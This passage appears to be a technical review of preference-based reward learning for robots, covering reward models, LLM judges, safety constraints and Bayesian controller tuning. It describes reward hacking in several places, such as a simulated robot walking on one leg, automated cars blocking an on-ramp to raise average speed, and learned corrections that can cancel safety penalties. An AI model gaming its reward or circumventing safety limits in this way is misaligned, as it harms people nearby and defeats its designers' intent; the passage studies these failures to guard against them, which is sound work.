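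A question can also be hard because it covers several qualities at once. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move toast to a plate with a spatula. In one clip it uses its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The paper's method lets people name their own criteria, such as speed, safety or carefulness, and pick a winner on each. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs and gave over 1,477 answers under 41 different labels. Each answer took about 50% less time than a single overall judgement, because people could give several answers after watching a pair once. At about five answers per pair, a whole pair would still take at least 2.5 times as long as one overall judgement.

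The reward model takes the name of the criterion as an input, so answers about "speed" can also inform scores for "fast". The policy learns to reproduce recorded behaviour given that behaviour's scores on each criterion, and an operator can then request high scores on all of them. On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method outperformed the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points.

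Some of that advantage could come from having more answers per pair. Torne and colleagues checked this in simulation by giving the overall-preference method as many comparisons as their own. On a task of putting objects into containers, the success rates were 84% and 79%, a difference within the margin of error. The gap was much larger on a task where the robot had to place a nut quickly on the right-hand peg but had seen fast examples only for the left-hand peg and slow ones for the right. Separate criteria seem to help most when no recorded example combines all the desired qualities.

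A separate safety score still only ranks behaviours, so it cannot replace a limit on contact force. The control used to select careful behaviour could also be used to select careless behaviour, because the policy trained on examples of both.

### Choosing better queries

In the worked example, the size of the update depended on the prediction error. If the reward model correctly predicts an answer with 95% confidence, that answer moves the scores only a tenth as far as it would at 50%. Lee and colleagues therefore tried selecting pairs with predictions near 50% and, separately, pairs on which the three reward models disagreed. Both methods worked better than random selection on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on two simpler tasks.

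Kadokawa and colleagues point out a weakness in this approach. A prediction near 50% can mean that the reward model lacks data or that the two clips are about equally good, in which case the person may be unable to choose between them. Their method keeps the "can't decide" answers and trains a second network to predict which pairs people will be able to judge. It also trains a new policy from scratch in each round and compares it with earlier ones, since successive versions of a single policy tend to behave alike. This reduces the number of human answers needed but requires more computing.

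The robot also earns a bonus, with 60% of the weight in its reward, for behaving in ways that people can easily tell apart from earlier behaviour. The bonus could encourage strange movements, so Kadokawa and colleagues put automatic limits on walking speed and collisions, partly because unrealistic behaviour is hard to judge.

They tested the method with a scripted teacher that gave no answer when the difference in quality between two walks fell below a threshold, which they based on the five participants. At the strictest threshold, a version without the bonus needed more than three times as many queries as the full method. Standard methods that compare clips from a single policy did not reach the target within 2,000 queries.

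Another way to ask people for fewer answers is to use the reward model's own confident predictions as extra labels, as SURF did in 2022. Any mistakes in those predictions then enter the model's training data. When Bai and colleagues compared methods on six simulated tasks with limited labels, SURF reached 43% of the score of robots trained on the true reward, and PEBBLE reached 53%.

### Overfitting and exploitation

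A small set of answers can make a reward model overconfident. In the worked example, each further update on the same pair would widen the reward gap between the two passes. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the fitting has no natural stopping point. The model's predictions become very confident on the clips in its data and less accurate on everything else.

Bai and colleagues limit this by treating each answer as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong. The best gap between the preferred clip and the other one is then finite:

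gap = ln( (1 − ε) / ε )

Fitting stops at a gap of about 4.6 points when ε = 0.01 and about 2.2 points when ε = 0.1. Larger values of ε worked better on tasks with few answers, where overfitting is worse, but very large values distorted the scores.

Overfitting matters for safety because the robot is trained to get high scores. If the arm happened to carry the cup high in most of the calm clips, the reward model might learn to score height instead of calmness, and the robot could then increase its reward by lifting the coffee above the person's head. Training tends to find such errors because it favours any behaviour that scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

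The errors also build up in the robot's estimate of future reward. On a running task, Bai and colleagues found it 32% too high with SURF and 25% too high with MRN, another earlier method. *STAR* cut the excess to 7% by adding a more cautious estimate, based only on actions in the robot's recorded experience, and steering the policy towards actions that score well on it. With 100 answers on a window-opening task, the full method succeeded 65% of the time. The success rate fell to 50% without the softened answers, 41% without the cautious estimate and 10% without either.

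Over the six tasks, *STAR* reached 94% of the score of robots trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for MRN, the best earlier method. These results used a scripted teacher that never made mistakes. Bai and colleagues also trained on an existing set of real human answers, where the advantage was much smaller. *STAR* beat the strongest competing method by about 5% on maze tasks and 3% on walking and hopping. On four robot-arm tasks it scored slightly below an older method, at 77.0 against 79.3. Bai and colleagues report a 29.7% improvement in this setting, far larger than *STAR*'s lead over the best competitor in their own table.

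Relying on familiar actions makes it harder to exploit the learned reward, but familiar actions are not necessarily safe. If the robot's recorded data includes many collisions with the table, hitting the table is a familiar action. Those steps still need to be marked as bad, and a contact sensor can do that without using any human comparisons.

Continuing to ask people to compare clips during training also helps, because later clips show what the robot is currently doing. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged robot could earn the maximum hand-written reward while walking on only one leg. They used 200 human answers to train a robot that walked on both. People could also correct a learned reward this way, provided the bad behaviour is common enough to appear in the clips they see.

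### Losing the original task

People will often want to adjust a robot that already works, for example to make it pass on the other side of a chair. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found in *FLoRA* that retraining the reward model on a few new answers can damage what it had already learned, which they call catastrophic reward forgetting.

In one experiment, a simulated arm could already close a drawer, and 200 new answers favoured closing it from the right. After retraining, only a narrow range of movements on the right received high scores. The robot learned to avoid the left side, but it could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer. The new answers compared only ways of closing the drawer, so they contained little information about why closing it mattered.

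Marta and colleagues instead freeze the original reward model and add a small correction to each layer:

new weights = W₀ + BA

W₀ contains the original weights, and B and A are two narrow matrices trained on the new answers. In their networks, a layer connecting 256 units to another 256 has 65,536 weights. The correction has only 8,192, which reduces the risk of overfitting. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged until training begins.

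The researchers tested the method on Spot, a four-legged robot that had learned to follow a person without colliding. The new preference was that it stay on one side of the person. Spot's built-in collision avoidance remained active, and they recorded a near collision whenever it overrode the policy.

| Method | Completed the task | Near collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Small correction | 65% | 10% |
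| SURF | 75% | 40% |
| Full retraining | 10% | 20% |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the difference in success between the small correction and SURF could easily be chance. Full retraining clearly damaged the original skill. SURF's result matters more for safety, because the robot usually completed the task but needed its collision avoidance much more often, a problem that the success rate alone would not show.

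In the drawer simulation with 200 answers, the correction retained more of the original reward than full retraining but learned the new preference less well. With 400 answers, it did better on both. A scripted teacher supplied the answers in all these experiments, including those on real robots, although the researchers report that answering the real-robot queries themselves made no difference.

A reward model can forget earlier lessons when it is trained on new answers, which is a strong reason to keep safety limits outside it. If a robot avoids people only because the learned reward gives collisions low scores, training on new answers about style can erase those low scores, but it cannot change a separate collision check.

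### Language models as judges

A language model can answer preference queries without getting tired, and it can read measurements that a person watching a video cannot see. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues gave a model numerical records of two robot movements, including speed, body height, tilt and foot contacts, and asked which was better overall. They used numbers because GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could not follow fine movements in video well enough, though newer models may do better.

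The method allows for mistakes by assuming that 15% of the answers are random. If the reward model predicts a probability P, training uses 0.85P + 0.075 instead, which cannot exceed 0.925. This cap limits the effect of any one bad answer. To reduce overfitting, the program trains nine reward models and averages the three that best predict answers held back from training.

Jian and colleagues added this learned reward to a hand-written one, and their robots learned difficult movements, such as a backflip by a four-legged robot. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a version without the hand-written reward, and it failed to produce useful walking. This was a harsh test because the method was designed to use both rewards, but the result suggests that one overall judgement gave too little guidance.

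MAPL asks the language model about velocity, stability and smoothness separately, much as Torne and colleagues asked people about separate criteria. It asks each question several times and takes the majority answer. For 100 pairs of simulated runs, Chen and colleagues compared the answers with rankings from an expert's hand-written reward.

| Way of asking | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
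|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP's overall question | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three separate answers | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| MAPL: separate prompts, majority vote | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The overall and separate figures are not directly comparable, because ranking two runs on smoothness alone may be easier than ranking them overall. In the last two rows, which use the same references, separate prompts with repeated questions improved accuracy on velocity and stability.

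MAPL then combines the three scores with fixed weights and rewards the robot for increasing the total from one step to the next. In simulation, policies trained with 500 labelled pairs per reward model and no hand-written reward matched or beat those trained on the expert's reward at following speed commands on flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles.

This is good evidence that a language model can save an engineer much of the work of writing a reward. The engineer still chose the three qualities and set their weights by hand, giving smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles. For a single robot, the language model also saves only a modest amount of human time. At 7 seconds per answer, a person could judge 500 pairs on three qualities in about three hours, though they would struggle to judge speed accurately from a video. The language model saves more time when engineers repeat the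 process for many robots and tasks.

The results do not show that such a judge can replace automatic safety checks. The expert's reward includes penalties for motor torque, joint-limit violations and collisions of the thigh or calf, but none of MAPL's three questions covers these. The published comparisons cover speed, body height and tilt, so a policy could do well on all of them while straining the robot's joints. Software can also calculate speed error and tilt exactly from the same records, whereas the language model ranked stability wrong in about a quarter of the pairs.

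Replacing people's judgements of comfort is harder still. A language model might predict reasonably well what most people would accept, but MAPL's accuracy figures measure agreement with an engineer's formula, not with people's experience of being near the robot. A model given only the distance between the bodies would miss the effect of arm posture that Gao and colleagues measured. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer would not help either, because this corrects inconsistent answers but not mistakes the model makes every time. Finding those mistakes requires answers from people, although far fewer than training the reward model from scratch would.

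## Joining a learned reward to automated limits in reinforcement learning

A robot with a learned comfort score and a contact sensor reading needs a rule for cases where the two conflict, because the motion that looks most comfortable may also brush the tabletop. There are three main ways to join the signals. In the table, r̂ is the reward learned from people, c is the cost signal and d is the cost budget.

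| Design | What the robot maximises | What sets the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | r̂ − w·c | A weight w that an engineer chooses |
| Learned correction | r₀ + r′, where r₀ is a known reward that may include penalties and r′ is fitted to people's answers | The answers, within any bounds on r′ |
| Constraint | r̂, while average total cost stays at or below d | The budget d |

The weight can also multiply the learned human reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies that reward by λ_H and adds it to the environment's own reward. Doubling λ_H has the same effect on the robot's choices as halving the entire environment reward, including any collision penalty.

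### A fixed weight and a changing reward model

Suppose policy A earns 10 points from the reward model and causes 0.2 collisions per episode, while policy B earns 8 points and causes 0.02 collisions per episode. The engineer sets the penalty weight at 15. Later, the program refits the reward model to new answers, and all the model's scores double.

| | Learned score | Collisions per episode | Total at weight 15 | Total after scores double |
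|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| Policy B | 8 | 0.02 | 7.7 | 15.7 |

The refit changes the winner from B to A, although people's ranking of the two policies and the policies' collision rates stay the same. Under a limit of 0.05 collisions per episode, B wins both times, because the learned scores don't affect whether a policy meets the limit.

B wins only if the weight exceeds the difference in score divided by the difference in collisions. That threshold is 2 / 0.18, or about 11.1, before the refit and 22.2 after it. A weight of 15 is therefore too small once the scores grow by more than 35%.

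Scores can easily double, because in the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 2 points between two clips means that people choose the better one 88% of the time, and a gap of 4 points means 98%. The scores therefore grow when the new answers are more consistent, or when the program trains for longer on the old ones. In the method of Bai and colleagues, lowering the setting for the assumed share of wrong answers from 10% to 1% also roughly doubles the largest gap between two clips.

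Methods that restrain the reward model also change its scale. Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, start from the problem that people judge clips from earlier policies while the robot keeps changing. When fitting the reward model, they therefore maximise

log-likelihood of the answers − β V

where V is the total learned reward that the current policy can expect to earn. If the answers are compatible with a score of anywhere between 2 and 5 for some behaviour that the robot now favours, subtracting V pulls the score towards 2. They report that this learned from fewer samples than PEBBLE and SURF on simulated locomotion tasks. Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *VARP*, apply a related idea to feedback from a vision-language model. Although V enters as a penalty, it has nothing to do with contact or torque, so it cannot serve as a safety limit. A larger β also tends to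 shrink the learned scores, which makes any separate collision penalty relatively stronger.

An engineer can rescale the learned scores to a fixed spread after every refit, which would undo a doubling of every score. But the spread depends on the recorded behaviour. If the robot records a few terrible clips, the spread widens, and rescaling shrinks the gap between A and B.

A constraint has a milder version of the same problem. The budget doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but the Lagrange multiplier that enforces it does. Suppose the multiplier is 15 when the scores double, and the robot switches to A. Collisions now exceed the budget by 0.15 per episode. With a step size of 1, the multiplier needs about 48 batches to pass 22.2, and until then the robot collides ten times as often as it did under B. If all the scores change by the same factor, scaling the multiplier by that factor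 would avoid the delay.

### Offering a range of trade-offs

Engineers can also choose the weight later. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, first train a policy on a baseline reward that designers wrote. They then ask people for comparisons, aiming to do so only where their input matters most, and train a reward estimator to produce Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. They used preferences from a user study to train a policy for a simulated robot moving among people. *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) describes the result as a smooth interpolation between the learned preferences and the baseline objectives.

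This lets someone see the available trade-offs before choosing one, which is easier than guessing a weight. But policies A and B are both Pareto-optimal, since A scores higher and B collides less. The method would offer both, because Pareto optimality sets no limit that would exclude A's 0.2 collisions per episode. Applying the budget first would remove A and leave people to choose among acceptable policies.

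The same care is needed when people state their preferences in words. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues connect language and vision models to a navigation policy with several adjustable objectives. If safety is one of those objectives, a request to hurry could reduce its weight.

### Residual Reward Models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, object that treating the baseline as a competing objective leaves someone to tune the weights by hand. They treat it instead as a first guess at the reward, which people's answers then correct:

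r̂(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

The prior reward r₀ is fixed before training. The correction r′ is a neural network that takes the state, the action and the value of r₀ as inputs. Training uses r₀ + r′ as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so r′ has to learn only the part of people's preferences that r₀ doesn't explain. For the coffee-carrying arm, r₀ might be the negative distance from the cup to its destination, and r′ might learn people's preference for moving the cup slowly past the chair.

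The design follows from assuming that the true reward lies near the prior, with normally distributed errors. The most probable correction, r′, then minimises the usual preference loss plus a multiple of r′², which penalises large corrections. In practice, Cao and colleagues replace the squared term with a function that keeps r′ between −1 and 1 and, within that range, penalises large corrections no more than small ones. They also scale down any prior that varies too widely for a correction of this size to fix.

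The rest follows PEBBLE, but without its opening phase of free exploration. The prior guides the robot's first movements instead, which also avoids the risk that PEBBLE's novelty bonus would pose on a real arm.

They tested three kinds of prior:

- a hand-written one, such as the negative distance from the gripper to the object plus the object to its goal
- one written as code by GPT-5, which received the task's source code and produced five candidates, of which the researchers kept the one that ran best
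- one inferred from recorded demonstrations, usually 50, by a technique called inverse reinforcement learning

The eight simulated tasks were pressing a button, sweeping an object into a hole, opening a door, unlocking a door, walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and versions of the button and sweeping tasks in which the robot relied on camera images. Each method had 10 training runs with different random seeds, and a scripted teacher gave 500 to 10,000 answers per run. A person taking 7 seconds per answer would need one to 19 hours to give as many. All three priors generally led to faster learning than PEBBLE.

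The quality of the prior still mattered. GPT-5's rewards worked best on the arm tasks that did not use images but led to slower learning on two-legged walking than a simple penalty for leaning over. The code for that task added up points for speed, posture and height, so a robot could collect half the maximum by standing still, and the correction first had to cancel that incentive.

The button-press task shows why the researchers keep the prior fixed. When they took a reward learned from demonstrations and retrained it on preference answers, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time, compared with 100% when they kept the same reward fixed and added a correction. They traced the failure to switching training losses, after which the gradients fell almost to zero and the reward model stopped learning. *FLoRA* found a different problem with retraining, that the model forgot what it had learned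 earlier, and also solved it by freezing the original model.

The preferences also contributed a great deal. Robots trained on the prior alone succeeded in at most 60% of tests on two of the arm tasks, and almost never on the image-based ones.

#### Noisy answers, real people and a real arm

Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of unreliable teacher on the button-press task and reported final success rates. A stochastic teacher errs mostly when two clips are nearly equal. A mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer to a fixed share of queries, however easy they are.

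| Method | Stochastic | 10% mistaken | 15% mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 prior | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Demonstration prior | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The columns cannot be compared because their training lengths differ and the preference-only method is PEBBLE in the stochastic column but MRN in the other two. Within each column, the prior helps a lot. But with the hand-written prior, the success rate halves when the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 15%, and people judging subtle differences could plausibly be wrong 15% of the time.

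Five volunteers answered 400 queries on a simulated window-opening task. Answering them would take about 47 minutes at 7 seconds per query. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often with a hand-written prior than with PEBBLE. The interface displayed each clip's total reward to help with doubtful pairs, which could have biased volunteers towards the task's official score. Cao and colleagues argue that the displayed reward didn't determine the answers, and show a type of comparison in which most people chose the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy.

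They also took policies trained in simulation and ran them, without further training, on a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed research arm. On the hardest task, picking up a cube and moving it to a target, their policy succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 simulated steps, while PEBBLE's never succeeded. On the pushing task, the difference by then was small, 95% against 90%. The paper reports each figure as an average over 100 attempts, but some of the rates, such as 33.3%, are impossible with 100 attempts and would fit 60. The preference answers used to train these policies came from the task's true reward, and the priors measured only distance. The experiment therefore shows that a rough prior can speed up learning for a real arm, but it doesn't test a safety penalty on one.

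### Whether the correction can cancel a penalty

The hand-written prior in the image-based tasks was a penalty. It gave the robot −1 for every step its gripper spent outside a permitted corridor and 0 for every step inside it. The corridor was 0.2 m wide and ran from the gripper's starting point to the object and from there to the target.

A correction between −1 and 1 is large enough to cancel this penalty and even reverse it:

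| | Prior | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the corridor | 0 | just above −1 | just below 1 |
| Outside the corridor | −1 | just above −2 | just below 0 |

A step outside can therefore score almost a full point more than a step inside. The network can also easily learn to cancel the penalty, because it receives the prior's value as an input and only has to output a number near +1 whenever that input is −1.

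People's answers could push the correction in this direction. Suppose a person compares two clips of 50 steps, the length used in these experiments. Clip A stays inside the corridor, and clip B spends 10 steps outside but looks smoother. Before any correction, their totals are 0 and −10, so the model predicts a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that the person will prefer B. If the person chooses B, the prediction error is close to 1, and the update is about as strong as a single answer can produce. The correction can put B ahead without approaching its bounds. Adding 0.11 to every step of B and subtracting 0.11 from every step of A changes the gap by 11 points.

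Cao and colleagues provide direct evidence that a learned correction can overturn a prior. They reversed the sign of a hand-written prior, so it rewarded the robot for staying away from its goal. The robot still learned to press the button 100% of the time, because the correction learned to favour behaviour that the prior scored badly. On the door-unlocking task, the reversed prior slowed learning compared with PEBBLE but did not prevent it. These results show robustness to bad priors, as Cao and colleagues say, but the training procedure cannot distinguish a wrong prior from a safety limit that the people giving preferences ignore.

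The experiments don't show how often this would happen with a real limit. The corridor was a hint about where to move, and the scripted teacher judged only progress on the task, so leaving the corridor could be harmless. The paper reports success rates but not how often the gripper left the corridor.

The risk that the learned correction will offset a penalty depends on whether people can see the violation. Someone who watches the arm hit the table will probably reject that clip, which supports the penalty. But motor torque isn't visible on video, so if people keep choosing a graceful motion that overloads a motor, the correction will learn to offset the torque penalty, even though nobody intended to relax it.

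A larger penalty helps only partly. If the penalty were 3 points for each step outside, no correction between −1 and 1 could make that step score higher than a step inside. But the robot maximises its total score over the whole episode, and one step outside might open a route on which each later step scores up to 2 points more. Two later steps that each gained the full 2 points would more than offset the penalty.

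### Restricting what people's answers can change

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also add a learned correction to a known reward, but they add two terms to the preference loss that discourage unnecessary changes:

- Where the known reward already ranks two runs as the person does, one term pulls the correction towards zero on both.
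- Where the known reward ranks them wrongly, the other term pulls the correction towards zero on the preferred run, so training mostly lowers the score of the rejected one.

This approach assumes that a hand-written reward usually goes wrong by rewarding bad behaviour too highly. In one simulation, the hand-written reward was the average speed of traffic, and automated cars maximised it by blocking the motorway's on-ramp so that nobody else could join. Training then needs to lower the reward for blocking the ramp and can leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

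The method also differs in pairing runs from the current policy with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers, so that people see the exploit beside ordinary behaviour. In four simulated problems (traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a toy gardening grid), it matched or beat every alternative, including the method of Cao and colleagues, within the available number of answers. The evidence is limited because the answers were simulated and each method was tested only three times, and none of the problems involved a robot arm.

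The first of these terms is an improvement for a safety penalty because it discourages training from changing the collision penalty when people agree with it. In the torque example, however, a person prefers the graceful motion that overloads the motor. The second term then leaves that motion's penalty intact and lowers the score of the safer motion instead, so the robot still ends up preferring the overload. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also weaken both terms over successive rounds so that people's answers can eventually override a known reward that was wrong, but those answers would override a correct limit in the same way.

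*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) divides the reward into a formal part, which a language model writes as code, and a residual part, which a network learns from comparisons of videos. A vision-language model makes the comparisons in place of people and estimates which frames mattered most. The program clips each part to between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the two.

The formal part also changes during training. The language model proposes several versions of the code, and the program keeps the one that best agrees with the preference answers. Ni and colleagues give the example of a robot hammering in a nail. If the program chose the code by task completion alone, it might favour a reward under which the robot strikes the nail with the handle. Choosing by agreement with preferences is meant to prevent that, but this method could also remove a safety term if a version without it happened to fit the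 answers better.

The paper reports better results than earlier methods on ten simulated manipulation tasks and five real ones. This is good evidence that code and learned scores complement each other in getting tasks done, but three details limit what it implies for safety:

- The two parts have equal ranges, so the learned part can fully offset the formal one. A step with −0.5 from the code and +0.5 from the network has a total of 0, the same as a step with the signs reversed.
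- Clipping removes differences between serious and minor violations. If a light brush and a hard blow both push the formal reward below −0.5, they count the same.
- In the simulated experiments, Ni and colleagues made the robot's arm transparent in the images used to train the learned reward, so that the network would attend to the objects. A network that never sees the arm cannot learn that people dislike how close its elbow comes.

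### Maximising a learned reward under a known budget

The remaining design is the constrained Markov decision process with the learned reward in place of the task reward, and its limit doesn't depend on people's answers. If the reward model mistakenly awards 100 points for swinging the cup over the person's head, a weighted penalty of 15 per collision will not stop the robot from doing this. A collision budget still rules out a policy with too many collisions, provided that training succeeds in meeting the budget.

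Keeping the signals apart also limits what the program has to update after each refit. It has to rescore every recorded step with the new reward model, but the recorded costs are still correct. If it keeps separate estimates of future reward and future cost, only the reward estimate goes out of date.

Few robot studies appear to test a preference-learned reward under a stated budget for a measured cost, though several come close. Kadokawa and colleagues limited speed and collisions while their walking robot learned from preferences. In *FLoRA*, the robot Spot learned a preference while its built-in collision avoidance stayed on, which amounts to a safety filter around a learned reward. Li and colleagues use the same Lagrangian method but learn the cost, rather than the reward, from preferences.

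The case for the constraint therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of scale and on results from testing each half separately. Joining the two halves could cause problems that neither set of experiments would reveal, such as bursts of violations after each refit, before the multiplier adjusts. A convincing test would train all three designs on the same human answers, refit the reward model several times, and count violations throughout training as well as at the end.

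### Double counting

People's answers also reflect their dislike of violations, so the reward model can learn to penalize collisions without an engineer specifying a penalty. If it does, adding an explicit penalty punishes the robot twice for the same collision.

Suppose people's answers imply that one collision is as bad as losing 10 points of comfort, and the engineer subtracts another 15, so the robot loses 25 points per collision. Consider a shortcut that gains 2 points and carries a 10% risk of collision. With the engineer's penalty alone, the expected loss is 1.5 points and the robot takes the shortcut. With both penalties, the expected loss is 2.5 points and the robot takes the longer route, even though nobody decided that it should be this cautious.

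Penalising collisions too little is more dangerous than penalising them too much. An engineer who notices the timid behaviour might cut the explicit penalty from 15 points to 5, which restores the intended total of 15 because the reward model supplies the other 10. As the robot improves, however, collisions disappear from the clips that people compare. If later refits rely mostly on recent answers, the reward model may stop penalising collisions, leaving only the explicit 5 points.

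Some designs make this overlap likely. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and colleagues add a reward learned from human preferences to whatever reward the environment already provides, and they expect that people may favour safety over performance. In their example, a car's prior reward includes −1 for coming too close to an obstacle and the learned reward is meant to teach it a safe speed, so both parts contain a judgement about safety.

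A learned correction reduces double counting because training fits the sum of the prior and the correction to people's answers. If the prior subtracts 15 points per collision and the answers imply a penalty of 10, the best correction is +5. If the correction is bounded between −1 and 1 on each step, it can make up only part of that difference. However, the correction reduces double counting by weakening the engineer's penalty, and it can cancel a limit people cannot see in the same way.

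Under a constraint, the overlap does less harm because the multiplier adds only as much penalty as is still needed to meet the budget. If the learned reward already keeps collisions below the budget, the multiplier falls towards zero. If a refit removes the learned penalty on collisions, the multiplier rises again, though with the delay described above. The robot may still be more cautious than the budget requires, but that extra caution comes from people's answers.

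Engineers could also try to remove the overlap from the answers themselves. They could show people only pairs of clips with the same measured cost, so that the number of collisions can't decide the answer. Alternatively, they could include the measured cost while fitting the reward model:

P(person prefers A to B) = σ( R(A) − R(B) − k [C(A) − C(B)] )

Here σ is the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability, C is the measured cost of a clip, and k is an estimate of how much people dislike a violation. After fitting, the engineer would discard the k term, keep R as the score for comfort, and use the constraint to handle violations. The separation would be imperfect, because a flexible network can detect a collision from the robot's movements and include part of the dislike in R. Estimating k would also require enough clips that contain violations.

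## Joining the two signals when tuning a physical controller

Many robots run on controllers that engineers have already designed, which leaves only a few numbers to choose. For the coffee arm, these might be its top speed near the chair, its maximum acceleration and how strongly it corrects a tilted cup. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 studies that tuned such numbers on real hardware. They note that a controller typically has fewer than ten of these numbers and that tens of trials may be enough to tune them, whereas training a neural network by reinforcement learning typically takes millions of interactions. Tuning is less flexible, however, because no choice of numbers can produce a motion that the controller's design rules out.

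### Why people can judge every trial

In reinforcement learning, people can judge only a tiny share of what a robot does. In controller tuning, however, each trial takes time and wears the hardware, and someone usually has to stand by to reset the robot. With little extra effort, that person can compare every trial with an earlier one.

The robot also has less opportunity to exploit a mistaken score than in reinforcement learning. If the statistical model overrates a setting, the program tries it next, the person watches it fail, and their answer corrects the model. But the correction comes only after a real arm has run with the bad setting, so automatic checks on force and contact matter from the first trial.

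### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Preferential Bayesian optimisation repeats four steps:

1. The program fits a statistical model to all the answers so far.
2. It uses the model to choose a new setting, or a pair of them.
3. The robot runs the new setting.
4. The person says whether the result was better or worse than the one it is up against.

The model assumes that every setting x has a hidden score f(x), which measures how much the person likes the result. A Gaussian process describes what the program knows about these scores. Before any answers, each score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and similar settings have similar scores. A common choice for the correlation between two settings a distance r apart is

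correlation = exp( −r² / 2ℓ² )

The length scale ℓ determines how far one result carries over to other settings. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1 and ℓ is 0.3, the correlation is 0.95 between settings 0.1 apart and 0.14 between settings 0.6 apart.

A second formula connects the scores to the answers:

P(person prefers A to B) = Φ( [ f(A) − f(B) ] / √2σ )

Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution, and σ is the random variation in how good a setting seems from one trial to the next. The formula serves the same purpose as the Bradley-Terry model but has a slightly different curve. If σ is 0.1, the person picks the better setting 76% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 92% of the time when it is 0.2.

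Suppose the arm has one parameter, its speed beside the chair, and the person prefers a speed of 0.2 to a speed of 0.8. With the values above, that single answer gives these estimates:

| Speed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated score | +0.52 | +0.42 | 0 | −0.52 |

The estimate for a speed of 0.3 rises even though the robot has never tried it, because 0.3 is close to 0.2. The estimates are still uncertain, since one comparison reduces the standard deviation at the two tested speeds only from 1 to about 0.85.

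To choose the next comparison, many programs maximise the expected score of the better of the two settings, E[ max( f(A), f(B) ) ]. Suppose the best setting so far has an estimated score of 0.5, and the program is considering two rivals:

| Rival | Estimated score | Standard deviation of the gap to the best | Expected score of the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to the best setting | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
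| Setting in an untested area | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The program picks the untested area even though that area has a lower estimated score, because a good result could bring a large gain and the person keeps the old setting if the result is bad. This makes the search efficient, but it also means running the robot with settings whose effects nobody knows.

### CrashPBO

A preference between two trials does not show how badly the worse one went. If a quadcopter hits the floor, the person can say only that the other flight was better, the same answer they would give for a slightly clumsy flight. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, give the person a second button to report a crash. Their method, CrashPBO, then records the crashed setting as worse than every successful one.

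Suppose trials A, B and C succeed, D crashes and a later trial E succeeds. The person compares each new trial with the best so far.

| Trial | What happens | Ordinary method records | CrashPBO records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Both succeed, B is better | B beats A | B beats A |
| C | Succeeds, B is still better | B beats C | B beats C |
| D | Crashes | B beats D | A, B and C all beat D |
| E | Succeeds, better than B | E beats B | E beats B, E beats D |

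With the ordinary method, D could still be the second-best setting after four trials. If the four settings are far apart and the person is consistent, D's estimated score is −0.34. With the two extra comparisons, D must come last, and its estimate falls to −1.03. The estimates for nearby settings also fall. In the earlier choice between rivals, lowering the estimate for the untested area from 0 to −1 reduces its value from 0.70 to 0.53, so the program would choose the small change instead.

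One press of the button supplies many comparisons because CrashPBO compares each crash with every success. With 17 successes and 3 crashes, it records 51 comparisons. This makes the model slower to fit, but the delay matters little when each trial takes a minute. CrashPBO never compares two crashed settings, and the first pair must include at least one success.

The crash report lowers a score but does not forbid anything. Menn and colleagues do not claim to guarantee safety, and they define a crash as unwanted behaviour that may need a reset but leaves the system recoverable. Their method therefore suits failures that the owner can tolerate a few times, which excludes harm such as a blow to a person's head.

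#### Results in simulation

Menn and colleagues first tested the method on mathematical functions with one to eight parameters, using computed answers in place of a person's. They compared three ways of choosing the opponent for each new trial. Higher performance scores are better.

| New setting faces | Crashes per trial, ordinary | Crashes per trial, CrashPBO | Performance, ordinary | Performance, CrashPBO |
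|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The previous trial | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Another new setting | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

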